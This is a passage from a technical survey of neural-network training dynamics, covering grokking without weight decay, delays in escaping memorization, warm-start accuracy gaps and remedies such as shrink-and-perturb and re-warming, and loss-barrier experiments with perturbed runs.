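Shrinking a network's weights can make it leave a memorizing solution, but a network can also leave one while its weights grow. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, produced grokking without weight decay on three common tasks, and the weight norm rose substantially as the networks generalized.

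### Grokking without weight decay

In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, a network trained using Adam without weight decay moved from memorizing to generalizing, so researchers had an example from the beginning of this happening without weight decay. But on small datasets, networks trained without it often stay at chance on new examples for as long as anyone trains them. Prieto and colleagues traced many of these failures to rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

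After a perfect fit, a classifier keeps lowering the cross-entropy loss by scaling up its logits. Its answers stay the same, but the margin, the gap between the correct logit and the other logits combined, widens. Calculating the loss involves adding e^(−margin) to 1. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, this sum rounds to exactly 1 when e^(−margin) is below about 0.00000006, which happens once an example's margin exceeds about 16.6. The computed loss on that example is then exactly zero, and so is the part of the gradient that would raise the correct logit. Prieto and colleagues call this Softmax Collapse, after the softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities.

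In their experiments, generalization stopped when the collapse began. With 64-bit arithmetic, the collapse came later and test accuracy rose further. They then replaced the exponential function in the softmax with one that grows only linearly, which keeps the numbers in a manageable range. Networks trained on 40% of the table for addition modulo 113 had been stuck at chance, but with this change they grokked without any explicit regularization. When the researchers instead removed the part of each update that only scales up the logits, the networks generalized with almost no delay. Much of the usual delay may therefore be time in which training increases the network's confidence in answers it already gives.

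Replacing the softmax also changes the loss, so it could have helped for other reasons. Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026), in *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, ruled this out by correcting the rounding error while keeping the loss mathematically the same. They trained networks without weight decay on a² + b² modulo 97. With the standard calculation, test accuracy reached 61%, then dropped to 23% when the margins hit the rounding limit around step 1,250. With the corrected calculation, it kept rising to 85%.

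The same rounding error explains "slingshots", sudden spikes in the training loss that Thilak and colleagues had linked to grokking in 2022. Adam divides each update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. While rounding sets the gradients to zero, this average shrinks. When a few examples fall back below the limit, their gradients become nonzero again, and Adam divides them by a tiny average and takes a huge step.

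The spikes disappeared with the corrected calculation. In runs with weight decay on addition modulo 31, the networks then generalized sooner and reached 100% test accuracy, compared with an average of 94% with the standard calculation. In those runs, the spikes had made it harder for the networks to leave the memorizing solution. Barron and colleagues argue that spikes can help some networks without weight decay, because a spike enlarges the weights and so lowers the effective learning rate.

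A classifier can grok without explicit regularization. Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking without weight decay leaves their explanation incomplete. They suggest that gradient descent itself favours efficient circuits and that weight decay adds to this effect. That would explain why weaker weight decay slows the escape from memorization but doesn't always prevent it.

### Why regression is different

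With a squared-error loss, the gradient vanishes at a perfect fit. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) analyses how weight decay affects a two-layer network trained with this loss. The output layer first learns to fit the data using hidden features that are still nearly random. After this fit, the gradient that reaches the hidden layer is roughly proportional to the strength of weight decay.

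A model with a single output weight v shows why. If the hidden feature has the value f and the target is y, minimizing ½(y − fv)² + ½λv² gives

v = fy/(f² + λ), which leaves the error y − fv = λy/(f² + λ)

Weight decay keeps the output slightly too small, which leaves an error that the hidden layer can learn from. With f = y = 1, this error is about 0.0099 when λ = 0.01 and zero when λ = 0. Tian trained such networks on 40% of the table for addition modulo 71, with 15 seeds. They grokked with a weight decay of 0.0002 but not without it.

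The argument applies only after the output layer has finished fitting the data. Earlier in training, the hidden layer can receive useful gradients without weight decay, and Tian found that this layer learns features faster if the output weights start at zero. In the *Omnigrok* experiment on molecules, the network was trained to predict a number without weight decay, yet its test loss fell late in training when its initial weights were large. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark attribute this to implicit regularization. A network trained on regression without weight decay can therefore grok if something else keeps changing its weights.

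### How long the escape takes

According to the proofs in simple models, the delay should be inversely proportional to both the step size η and the weight decay λ. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, measured the relationship in 384 combinations of settings. The networks had two hidden layers and learned addition modulo 113 or division modulo 97, using AdamW. The fitted formula was

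T ∝ H^(−0.27) D^(−2.04) η^(−0.50) λ^(−0.64)

where T is the number of steps until test accuracy exceeds 95%, H is the number of units per layer and D is the share of the table used for training. Doubling the share of data cuts the time about fourfold. Doubling the weight decay divides it by 1.6, doubling the step size by 1.4, and doubling the width by only 1.2.

The exponents for weight decay and step size are closer to zero than the −1 the theory predicts, but T includes the time the network takes to memorize, which the theory treats separately. The fit also uses only the 297 runs that generalized within 150,000 steps, so it leaves out the slowest ones, many of which had weak weight decay. Both choices probably make the effect of weight decay look smaller.

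Manir and Rupa directly measured the gap between memorizing and generalizing. They trained a four-layer network with SGD on 20% of all addition problems modulo 97, using three seeds per setting and up to 400,000 steps. The table gives their results, and its last column is the product of the first and third.

| Weight decay | Runs that generalized | Average delay (steps) | Weight decay × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
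| 0.00001 | 0 of 3 | none within the limit | – |
| 0.00005 | 1 of 3 | 388,000 | 19 |
| 0.0001 | 3 of 3 | 220,000 | 22 |
| 0.0005 | 3 of 3 | 45,333 | 23 |
| 0.001 | 3 of 3 | 25,333 | 25 |
| 0.002 | 0 of 3 | never fitted the training data | – |

The delay is close to inversely proportional to weight decay, as the theory predicts. At a weight decay of 0.00001, this relationship implies a delay of more than two million steps, over five times the experiment's limit. The runs that failed at weak weight decay therefore seem to have ended before the networks had time to generalize. At 0.002, only twice the best value, the networks couldn't memorize their training data because weight decay shrank the weights faster than training could build them up.

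The pattern was less regular for a transformer trained with AdamW. Its average delay fell from about 203,000 steps at a weight decay of 0.1 to 35,000 at 0.5, rose to 65,000 at 2, and fell again to 24,000 at 5.

Kataria conjectures that memorizing solutions are stable below a weight decay of about 1. Nearly all the networks trained at or above that value generalized, but so did just under 60% of those trained at 0.1, the weakest setting tried. The networks that didn't generalize were trained for only 150,000 steps, so a long delay explains the results at least as well as permanent memorization does.

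The starting weights also affect the delay. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, enlarged them in a small network for addition modulo 53 and found that the delay grew almost linearly with the scale. The norm account predicts a slower, logarithmic increase, so it seems not to capture the full effect of large starting weights. The trained networks still ended up similar, with embedding values gathered around −0.4 and 0.4 at every scale. But with a more extreme start, in which every weight was between 1.6 and 2, test accuracy stayed much lower.

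Seeds can also make a large difference. Manir and Rupa trained a two-layer network with five seeds and an otherwise identical recipe. Four runs generalized after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps, and the fifth hadn't generalized by step 400,000. When Kataria repeated ten settings with five seeds each, the time to generalize typically varied by only about 8%. The amount of data may explain the contrast, since Manir and Rupa used 20% of the table and Kataria used at least 30%. Small differences between starts may have large effects when a network has barely enough data to generalize.

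### What changes during the plateau

A network's features may keep improving during the long plateau, even though test accuracy barely changes. Chou and colleagues tracked the features of plain networks and transformers in modular addition, permutation composition and a task on strings of bits. They estimated how many dimensions the features need for a flat boundary to separate the classes reliably; fewer dimensions mean better-organized features. On test examples, between 5% and 50% of the total improvement came before test accuracy began to rise. The features improved both while the network was fitting its training data and afterward. Over the same period, updates to the last layer favoured the training examples, so the better features didn't yet improve the network's answers on test examples.

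Features improve during some grokking plateaus but not others. *Grokking vs. Learning* (Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and colleagues, 2025) compared modular addition with a physics task in which a network classifies a 16-by-16 grid of up and down spins as ordered or disordered. Larger starting weights induced grokking in both tasks. In modular addition, the hidden units became more specialized throughout the plateau before generalization. This counts against a strict version of the lazy-to-rich account, in which features start to change only when the network begins to generalize. In the spin task, the features did not improve during the plateau, and the weights moved almost straight towards zero.

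The spin network thus behaved much like the three-weight model, where a useful solution appears once what remains of the large initial weights has decayed. The modular-addition network was also learning new features while it appeared to be stuck.

### Whether the delay leaves a trace

Manning-Coe and colleagues also asked whether a network that groks ends up different from one that generalizes steadily. They changed only the size of the starting weights, keeping the data, architecture and regularization the same. Networks with large starting weights grokked, while those with small ones learned steadily. Both kinds of network learned the same features. In the spin task, units in the final hidden layer tracked the energy of the pattern, which depends on how many neighbouring spins disagree. In modular addition, each hidden unit responded mainly to one frequency, the k in the circular method.

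Some networks encoded these features more efficiently than others. The researchers measured this by setting the smallest weights to zero and checking how much accuracy remained. In modular addition, steadily trained networks that started with smaller weights could lose more of their weights and stay accurate. Networks that had grokked were less compressible, and the size of their starting weights made little difference.

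In the most extreme case, with small initial weights and ten times the usual weight decay, removing 95% of the weights lowered accuracy by only 5%. But that network's frequency structure was already breaking down, so its features had changed somewhat.

The difference in efficiency also depended on other training settings, and it disappeared when the batch size was raised from 64 to 200. On the spin task, there was no clear relationship between starting scale and compressibility. In *Same features, different encodings*, a later conference talk, Manning-Coe, Gliozzi and Stapleton reported that the two routes also led to the same features on MNIST.

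In modular addition, two networks that have both learned the whole table give the same answers even if their encodings differ, because the table contains every possible input.

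## Starting from weights already shaped by data

Data can shape a network's starting weights in several ways. A batch of images can set their scale, training on many related tasks can tune them for learning new ones, and a warm start reuses the weights of an earlier run. A warm-started network, trained on half its data and then on all of it, usually scores a few points lower on new examples than one trained on all the data from random weights. Larger training steps, relative to the size of the weights, often close this gap. In one small model, however, SGD provably stays stuck after a long earlier run.

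### Setting the scale with a batch of data

In a deep network, a small error in the scale of the starting weights compounds from layer to layer. If every layer enlarges its input by a factor of 1.5, the signal is about a thousand times too large after 17 layers. *All you need is a good init* (Mishkin and Matas, 2015) uses real data to correct the scale. Its method, LSUV, passes a small batch through the first layer, measures the variance of the layer's outputs, and divides the layer's weights by the square root of that variance. It then repeats this for each later layer, so every layer's outputs start with a variance of about 1.

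Layer-sequential unit-variance (LSUV) initialization is meant to make very deep networks trainable. A 17-layer network reached 93.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with LSUV and 91.8% with one standard random start, but failed to train with another. On ImageNet, LSUV slightly raised one network's final accuracy and lowered another's by 1.3%, a drop that Mishkin and Matas could not explain.

Krähenbühl, Doersch and colleagues (2015), in *Data-dependent Initializations of Convolutional Neural Networks*, also adjust the initial weights so that the layers learn at similar rates. Multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten can leave the network's function unchanged. But the first layer then has weights ten times as large and a gradient ten times as small, so it learns far more slowly relative to the size of its weights. The method needs only a few dozen images to measure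 and correct such differences. Krähenbühl and colleagues note that on small datasets, networks from different starts can fit the training data equally well and still perform very differently on new images.

Correct variances don't guarantee a good start. *Rapid training of deep neural networks without skip connections or normalization layers* (2021) points out that a network scaled by LSUV can still badly distort how similar different inputs are by the time they reach its later layers.

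### Learning the starting weights across many tasks

Meta-learning searches for starting weights from which a network can learn any task of a certain kind in a few steps. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, used a method that allows a single step on each task:

θ′ = θ − α ⊙ ∇L_train(θ)

Here θ is the shared starting point, α holds a separate step size for every weight, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The method adjusts θ and α so that the adapted weights θ′ have a low loss on new examples, averaged over many tasks.

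Bencomo and colleagues trained 430 models in this way to find out whether a learned start can replace a suitable architecture. They compared plain fully connected networks, convolutional networks, transformers and LSTMs, an older type of network for sequences. One test was to tell apart 20 handwritten characters from five examples of each:

| Architecture | Random start, 200 steps | Learned start, 1 step |
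|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 28.5% | 75.3% |
| Convolutional | 73.6% | 94.9% |
| LSTM | 8.3% | 26.0% |
| Transformer | 11.9% | 89.6% |

The transformer did better from a learned start than a convolutional network did from a random start, although convolution is designed for images. On a simpler task, learning a logical rule from a few examples, learned starts almost eliminated the differences between architectures. These results reflect the learned step sizes as well as the starting weights, because Bencomo and colleagues did not test the weights alone.

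A learned start can also hurt performance. In another task, the networks had to infer the function x mod m from noisy examples. After meta-training with m between 1 and 20, every architecture failed when m was between 21 and 40, with mean squared errors above 50. Random starts gave lower errors, but they had ten steps to adapt while the learned starts had only one. Plots for one LSTM show it fitting curves like those from meta-training, even when the examples clearly indicated a different function.

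### The warm-start gap

A company that receives new data every day could save computation by continuing training from yesterday's weights. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, tested how this affects accuracy. They split a training set randomly into two halves, trained a network on the first half until it converged, then continued training it on the full set. For comparison, they trained another network on the full set from random weights. Both halves came from the same source, and all the labels were correct.

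They used batches of 128 and a step size of 0.001, without augmentation. On CIFAR-10, the average accuracies on held-out images were:

| Network and optimizer | First half only | Warm start | Fresh start | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 41.7% | 51.7% | 56.2% | 4.5 |
| ResNet-18, Adam | 70.5% | 74.4% | 78.0% | 3.6 |
| Three-layer network, SGD | 37.2% | 37.4% | 39.0% | 1.6 |
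| Three-layer network, Adam | 36.0% | 36.1% | 39.4% | 3.3 |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 37.9% | 39.6% | 40.5% | 0.9 |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 31.8% | 33.3% | 33.8% | 0.5 |

The three-layer network barely improved when it was trained on the full dataset starting from the weights it had learned on half of it. The ResNet did improve, but less than it would have from a fresh start. Warm-started and fresh ResNets both fitted the training data perfectly, so the difference did not show up in the training loss. Warm starting did little harm to logistic regression, as expected for a model with a convex loss.

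The accuracy gap was 6.4 points for a ResNet-18 trained with Adam on CIFAR-100, but only 0.1 on SVHN, an easier set of photographed house numbers. The gap was smaller when the first round of training included more of the data. Stopping the first round early didn't prevent it, because a few epochs on half the data were enough to lower the final accuracy. When Ash and Adams added CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time and trained to convergence after each addition, the gap grew as the data accumulated.

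### Remedies that failed

Ash and Adams first tried other batch sizes and other step sizes up to 0.1. Some warm-started networks then matched fresh ones, but took about as long to train. The final weights of these warm-started networks also had little correlation with their starting weights, so the networks had apparently recovered by forgetting most of the first round of training.

With L2 penalty coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.01, warm-started networks stayed 4 to 5 points behind fresh networks trained with the same penalty. The weight-decay clock of Das and colleagues may explain why. At a step size of 0.001, even 350 epochs with a coefficient of 0.001 would bring the clock only to about 0.09, far too little to erase the effect of the starting weights. A coefficient of 0.1 would bring it to about 9, which was enough in the image networks Das and colleagues trained. Yet Ash and Adams still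 found a gap of 8.8 points with that coefficient, though their accuracies varied by 4 to 6 points between runs.

Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered images, left a gap of at least 2 points between the warm-started and fresh networks, and so did a penalty on overconfident answers. Retraining the last layer before the rest of the network didn't help either. Adding random noise to all the weights brought the warm-started network to 54.4%, close to the fresh network's 55.2%, but training took 165 minutes instead of 34.

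### Shrink and perturb

The remedy that worked changes the weights once, between the two rounds of training:

θ_start = cθ_old + p

Here c is a shrink factor between 0 and 1, and p is a small random number drawn separately for each weight. The full procedure, called shrink-and-perturb, is:

1. Train the network on the data available so far.
2. When new data arrive, multiply every weight by c, for example 0.6.
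3. Add the weights of a newly initialized network, scaled down to, say, a hundredth of their size.
4. Train on the old and new data together.

With c = 1 and no noise, this is a warm start. With c = 0, it is a fresh start with smaller weights.

Ash and Adams explain the effect by the balance of gradients between old and new examples. After the first round, the old examples have almost no error, so the new ones dominate the gradient. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident without changing the classes it predicts, at least in a simple ReLU network without bias terms or normalization. In such a network with three layers, c = 0.6 multiplies the outputs by 0.6³, or 0.216. If there are two classes and the correct one's output is 10 higher than the other's, shrinking reduces the difference to 2.16 and raises the loss on that example from about 0.00005 to 0.11. The old examples then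 contribute to the gradient again, while the network keeps the features it has learned.

When images arrived 1,000 at a time, c = 0.6 gave the same accuracy as fresh starts with much less training, and smaller values of c could give higher accuracy. Shrink-and-perturb also helped when the first round of training used a different dataset. In that setting, an ordinary warm start often helped if the new dataset was small but often hurt if it was large. With c = 0.3, the network did at least as well as the better of a warm and a fresh start in both cases. *FIRE* (2026) groups shrink-and-perturb with later methods, such as DASH, that restart training from an intermediate point.

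### Combined remedies and soft weight rescaling

The gap could arise because the network fits new data less well or because it generalizes less well from that data. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, distinguished between these explanations using four combinations of network and image dataset. They first trained each network on 10% to 100% of the images, with up to half of the labels replaced by random ones, and then on the full set with correct labels. Smaller subsets and noisier labels both lowered the final test accuracy, and it fell most when the two were combined. The networks still fitted the final training set almost perfectly.

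Four methods designed to keep networks trainable sped up fitting but did not improve accuracy on new images. L2 regularization, augmentation and shrink-and-perturb did improve it, and augmentation helped more than L2 regularization. Combining all three came closest to matching the accuracy of a fresh network, even after the worst start, in which the network was first trained on 10% of the images with half the labels randomized. However, the version of shrink-and-perturb that Lee and colleagues used took 80% of each weight from its original random value and only 20% from its trained value, so the network was much closer to a fresh start than to a warm one.

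They also propose a gentler reset. One network trains normally while a second keeps a slowly moving average of the first network's weights, and the first periodically restarts from that average. This did about as well as other resets but didn't cause a sudden drop in accuracy.

Oh, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling*, shrink the weights a little at every step instead of once. They multiply each layer's weights W by

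(r‖W_init‖ + (1 − r)‖W‖) / ‖W‖

where ‖W_init‖ is the layer's norm at initialization. With r = 0.01, each step moves the norm 1% of the way back to its original value. They also rescale the bias terms, so that in networks without normalization all the outputs change by the same factor and the predicted classes stay the same.

After a warm start on half the data, rescaling matched or beat the alternatives in small networks and in the larger VGG-16. In VGG-16, L2 penalties gave no advantage, while rescaling did better than shrink-and-perturb and exceeded the accuracy of a fresh network trained without regularization. The comparison with the fresh network overstates how well rescaling repairs a warm start, because rescaling also raised VGG-16's accuracy from 39.1% to 43.5% when training began from random weights.

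### Critical learning periods

Achille, Rovere and Soatto found that a network trained first on blurred images and then on sharp ones did worse than one trained only on sharp images. The longer it trained on blurred images, the worse it did. They called the early phase a critical learning period, by analogy with the development of animal vision. Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, replicated the effect with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. After up to about 140 epochs on heavily pixelated images and then 160 on clean ones, the network was still less accurate than one trained on clean images for the same total time.

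A first phase of training on only 1,000 clean images, 2% of the training set, did even more damage than training on the degraded images. The damage also depended on the type of degradation. At moderate strength, changes in brightness caused no measurable deficit, blur caused a deficit of less than two points, and pixelation or glass-like distortion caused a deficit of more than two.

However, the experiment changes the step size as well as the data. The step size started at 0.1 and shrank by 3% every epoch. After 140 epochs, when training switched to clean images, it was about 0.0014, roughly 70 times smaller than at the start. When Pawlak reset the step size to 0.1 for the second phase, the deficit from the 1,000-image start disappeared, and the deficit from degraded images nearly disappeared. Larger resets led to better recovery. Much of the apparent critical period therefore comes from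 the schedule rather than a permanent change in the network.

Pawlak also degraded only some of the ten classes. The trained networks often confused clean classes with the degraded ones, an error that an overall accuracy figure can hide. He reports that resetting the step size was less effective against this kind of damage.

### A few points or tens of points

A warm start on correct labels typically lowers accuracy by a few points, while the random-label starts of Liu and colleagues lowered a ResNet18's by almost 29 points with plain SGD. The step sizes make these figures hard to compare. Ash and Adams used a step size of 0.001, and Das and colleagues found that SGD at this step size preserves most of the influence of the starting scale. Ash and Adams's freshly initialized ResNet reached only 56.2% with SGD but 78.0% with Adam, so its random start may have held it back. The warm-started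 network was therefore compared with a weak baseline.

Pawlak's results allow a fairer comparison, since he and Liu and colleagues both began the second phase with a learning rate of 0.1 and weight decay. With these settings, the 1,000-image start no longer reduced accuracy, but the random-label start still reduced it by about four points until Liu and colleagues added momentum or data augmentation. The recipes differ in other ways, but random labels seem to leave a worse starting point.

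A likely reason is that the network has to unlearn what it learned from random labels. Fitting them requires a sensitivity to tiny differences that is harmful for the real task, whereas features learned from correct labels remain useful when more images arrive, even if they are tuned too closely to the first ones. Consistent with this, Lee and colleagues found that the damage increased with the share of random labels. The number of initial errors can't explain the damage, since plain SGD corrected them without moving the weights far.

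### Effective learning rate

Lyle, Sokar and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?*, propose that warm-started networks generalize poorly because their steps have become too small relative to their weights. Their argument is clearest for a scale-invariant network, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves the outputs unchanged, as is roughly true of many networks with normalization layers. For such a network, the effective learning rate is

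η/‖θ‖² for gradient descent, and η/‖θ‖ for adaptive optimizers such as Adam

Larger weights therefore slow gradient descent more than they slow Adam, as happened in Das and colleagues' image networks. Weights often grow during training, which lowers the effective learning rate even if η stays the same.

Lyle and colleagues conjecture that grokking and recovery from a warm start are the same process. A network that groks first memorizes using features based on its random starting weights, then replaces them with features that generalize. A warm-started network has to replace features learned from earlier data. If both depend on a high effective learning rate, a method that speeds up grokking should also close the warm-start gap.

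Their method, called re-warming, repeats these steps:

1. Take an ordinary optimizer step.
2. Rescale each layer's weights to the norm they had at initialization.
3. At fixed times, or when a statistical test detects a change in the loss, raise the step size again.
4. Lower it gradually until the next increase.

Rescaling keeps the norm constant, so the schedule for η directly controls the effective learning rate.

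### Re-warming a network that has memorized

To test the grokking half of the conjecture, Lyle and colleagues trained a small transformer on 20% of the table for addition modulo 117. Nearly all runs fitted the training examples within about 1,000 steps. If the norm of the weights was free to change, the networks needed strong weight decay to generalize reliably. They generalized quickly across random seeds when the researchers periodically rescaled the weights to hold the norm roughly constant.

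Grokking did not require the weight norm to fall, which was also true in Prieto and colleagues' experiments. Weight decay may help partly because shrinking the weights makes each training step larger relative to them.

A high effective learning rate was not always enough. After Lyle and colleagues added normalization layers, the rescaled networks stopped generalizing because the inputs to the attention layer had become too large for that layer to train well. Applying weight decay to the normalization layers' scale parameters fixed this.

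They then tested whether a long period of memorization makes a network harder to change. They trained networks for up to several hundred thousand steps at a step size too low for grokking, and only then raised it. Judging by test accuracy before the increase, the memorizing solution would have looked permanent. Raising the step size to 0.01 reorganized the features and led to generalization, even after the longest initial training, but raising it to 0.001 did neither.

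### Re-warming after a warm start

To test warm starts, Lyle and colleagues trained convolutional networks on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10 for 70 epochs, then on the full set for another 70. Raising the step size again, known as re-warming, brought all three groups to the same final accuracy when weight growth was limited, but not when the weights could grow freely. Networks with freely growing weights made updates of similar size in the second phase, but their features changed less. In Pawlak's experiment, weight decay may have limited weight growth enough for a simple reset to work.

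The step size doesn't have to increase when the new data arrives, as long as a full cycle follows the increase. In some set-ups, however, closing the gap required a larger step size than the network had used in the first phase.

Lyle and colleagues also applied the idea to reinforcement learning, training programs to play Atari games from their own attempts. A program's data keep changing as it improves, so early experience can interfere with later learning. For one program that made relatively few updates per game step, repeatedly raising the step size worked better than keeping it constant, but gradually lowering it once worked about as well. With four times the usual number of updates, repeatedly raising the step size helped in several games and caused instability in others. Limiting this to ten cycles early in training, then keeping the step size constant and low, gave large improvements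 more consistently. These experiments measured game scores, so they don't show whether the gains came from overwriting memorized features.

That larger steps help in both cases is consistent with the conjecture, but it doesn't prove that grokking and recovery are one process, since larger steps speed up many kinds of change. Still, the image experiments suggest that the usual warm-start deficit isn't permanent. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) describes the network in Ash and Adams's experiment as trapped in a basin that generalizes poorly. This fits training with small steps, but the same networks can leave the basin when the steps are larger.

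### When SGD stays stuck

Larger steps do not always help. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Gate Disagreements Can Limit Plasticity*, proved that after long training on one task, SGD can stay stuck on the next even though its average gradient points to a way out. Their network has two ReLU units, and its inputs are random points in a disk. In the first task, the right answer is the point's horizontal coordinate if positive, and zero otherwise. One unit can compute this, so training turns both units towards the same direction. In the second task, the right answer is the point's distance from the centre, and a good fit requires the units to point in opposite directions.

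During the first task, weight decay of strength λ shrinks the angle between the units roughly as e^(−λT), where T is the training time (steps multiplied by step size). When the task changes, the gradient averaged over all possible inputs pushes the units apart at a rate of 2/π − λ. For λ = 0.05, escape from this alignment takes about 0.085T plus a constant, so a network trained on the first task for 400 time units should need about 34 time units plus that constant to escape.

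SGD sees only a few inputs at a time, and almost none of them can separate the units. If the angle between the units is δ radians, only a share δ/π of the inputs activates one unit but not the other. Every other input changes both units in the same way, while weight decay continues to shrink the angle. The useful inputs therefore become rarer at every step until SGD happens to draw one. With batch size b and step size η, the expected number of useful inputs over the whole of later training is roughly

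bδ/(πλη)

For δ = 0.0001, λ = 0.05, η = 0.01 and a batch size of 1, this is about 0.06. In most runs, no useful input ever appears, however long training continues. In simulations, 8% of runs with a batch size of 1 escaped, compared with 94% with a batch size of 64.

Zhao and colleagues also trained networks from 64 random starts on the first task and then switched to the second, with b = 16 and step size η = 0.001. After 200, 300 and 400 time units on the first task, SGD escaped from 59, 20 and 7 of the starts, while the averaged gradient escaped from all 64 every time. According to the theorem, once the time T spent on the first task exceeds a multiple of log(b/η), SGD will probably stay stuck for a time that grows exponentially with 1/η. But for any fixed T, sufficiently small steps allow it to escape. The proof covers just over 1% of ordinary random starts.

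Larger batches and *smaller* steps help in this model, because both let SGD process more inputs before the angle closes. The effect of weight decay is also reversed. It brings the units together during the first task and keeps them together during the second. When Zhao and colleagues turned off weight decay for the second task, networks continued to escape throughout the run.

The proof doesn't explain the warm-start gap, because the stuck network cannot fit its new task at all, while warm-started image networks fit their training data perfectly and fail only on new images. A wider network might also use other units to fit the second task. But the proof does identify an obstacle that the noise in shrink-and-perturb could remove. Noise that opened an angle of 0.01 radians would raise the expected number of useful inputs to about 1,000 at b = 16 and η = 0.001.

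## Measurements of the loss landscape: perturbed runs and randomly drawn networks

One way to probe the loss landscape is to train two copies of a network that differ by a tiny change to the weights, then check whether they end in the same basin, a connected region of low loss. Changing a single weight at the start of training is enough to send an image network into a different basin, but its accuracy stays about the same. Another method is to draw weights at random, without any training, and keep the networks that fit the training data. These networks generalize better than chance, so the landscape does favour generalizing solutions, but trained networks do better still in most comparisons.

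### Loss barriers

To test whether two trained networks lie in the same basin, researchers measure the loss along the straight line between their weights. The loss barrier is the largest rise on this line. For networks with weights θ_A and θ_B, it is

barrier = max over α of [L(αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B) − αL(θ_A) − (1 − α)L(θ_B)]

where α runs from 0 to 1. The first term is the loss of a blend of the two networks. Subtracting the other two terms removes the effect of any difference between the losses at the two ends.

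The product model from the section on proofs gives a simple example of a barrier. Its output for the input 1 is ab, and both (4, 1) and (1, 4) give the correct answer, 4. At their midpoint, (2.5, 2.5), the output is 6.25, so the squared error rises from 0 to 5.06, which is the height of the barrier.

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, measured the loss at 11 evenly spaced points on each line. They treat a barrier of zero as a sign that two networks share a basin. This is an extra assumption, because one line without a rise in loss doesn't show the landscape around it.

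### Changing a single weight

Their experiment has four steps:

1. Train a network for some number of steps, possibly none.
2. Copy it, and make a small change to the copy's weights.
3. Train both networks on the same batches in the same order, with the same augmentation.
4. Measure the barrier between the two final networks.

Without the change in step 2, the two networks end up identical, so any difference between them comes from that change. Frankle and colleagues (2020) used a similar design but gave the two copies different batches and augmentation after the split. They found that copies split very early ended in different basins, while copies split later ended in the same one. Kwok and colleagues used identical batches, so they could separate the network's own sensitivity from the effect of continuing noise.

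Their main experiment trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with SGD for 25,000 steps, or 64 epochs. Changing the starting weights by 0.01% of their overall size produced a large barrier. The researchers then changed fewer and fewer weights and found that changing just one was enough. That change was much smaller than the differences hardware can introduce between two supposedly identical runs. Fixing the random seed therefore doesn't guarantee that a run will end in the same basin, unless the hardware also repeats every calculation exactly.

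This sensitivity fades quickly. The same changes produced much smaller barriers when the researchers made them 125 steps into training. Halfway through training, only a change of about 10% of the starting scale produced any barrier. Shallower, wider networks were more stable, and so were networks whose step size rose more slowly at the start, but combining the two didn't remove the barriers from changes at step zero. The effect of weight decay is unclear, because it makes training less stable according to the paper's main text but slightly more stable according to the appendix.

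These results show that even a tiny change to the starting point can alter the basin where training ends. Nobody could predict the basin from the starting point in practice, though, and the choice of basin made almost no difference to accuracy. Across all the training recipes that Kwok and colleagues tried on CIFAR-10, average test accuracy stayed between 88% and 90%. A random start with one altered weight is still an ordinary random start, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a network starts at a memorizing solution.

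### Networks that start from pretrained weights

Pretrained networks are usually much more stable. Kwok and colleagues pretrained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, and then fine-tuned it (continued training it) on CIFAR-10. They started fine-tuning from weights saved either about 30% of the way through pretraining or at its end. In both cases, changes of up to 1% of the usual starting scale left a barrier of 0.00, even when made at the beginning of fine-tuning. When they pretrained on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, the barriers were at most 0.01. With weights saved after only 0.24% of pretraining, the barriers were closer to those from a random start.

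The weights of the two copies still moved apart. In the fine-tuning runs on CIFAR-10, the final distance between them was 38 to 42, whether the initial change was 0.001% or 1% of the starting scale. The networks therefore ended at different points in the same basin.

More pretraining doesn't always make fine-tuning more stable. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned the language model MultiBERT from its weights after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. In two of the five tasks, the final weights were the least stable starting point, with the largest barriers. In one of these tasks, QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. The final weights gave the best accuracy on it, 91%, compared with 89% and 84% for the two earlier sets.

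OLMo, a language model with a billion weights, also tended to be less stable when fine-tuned on school mathematics problems after longer pretraining. An image transformer that had an extra round of training on ImageNet had barriers about ten times as large as those of a model of the same size that had not. Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pretraining can fit a network too closely to its original data and make it brittle, but they did not test this explanation. Each fine-tuning result is an average of only two runs.

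In the small image networks, the pretrained weights seem to determine which basin fine-tuning reaches, but they don't necessarily keep the network near its starting point. The barrier is measured between two copies trained with the same recipe, and both could move far from their shared start and still end up in the same basin. A recipe with larger steps might take both of them elsewhere, as it did for the warm-started networks of Lyle and colleagues.

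### Why different basins can hold the same behaviour

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a loss barrier on the straight line between them, because the order of the units in a hidden layer is arbitrary. For example, a network with two ReLU units might compute ReLU(u₁x) + ReLU(u₂x). With (u₁, u₂) = (1, −1), the first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones, so the output is |x|. With (−1, 1), the units swap roles and the output is the same. But halfway between the two networks is (0, 0), which outputs zero for every input. If the training examples are x = 1 and x = −1, both with target 1, the mean squared error rises from 0 at either network to 1 at the midpoint.

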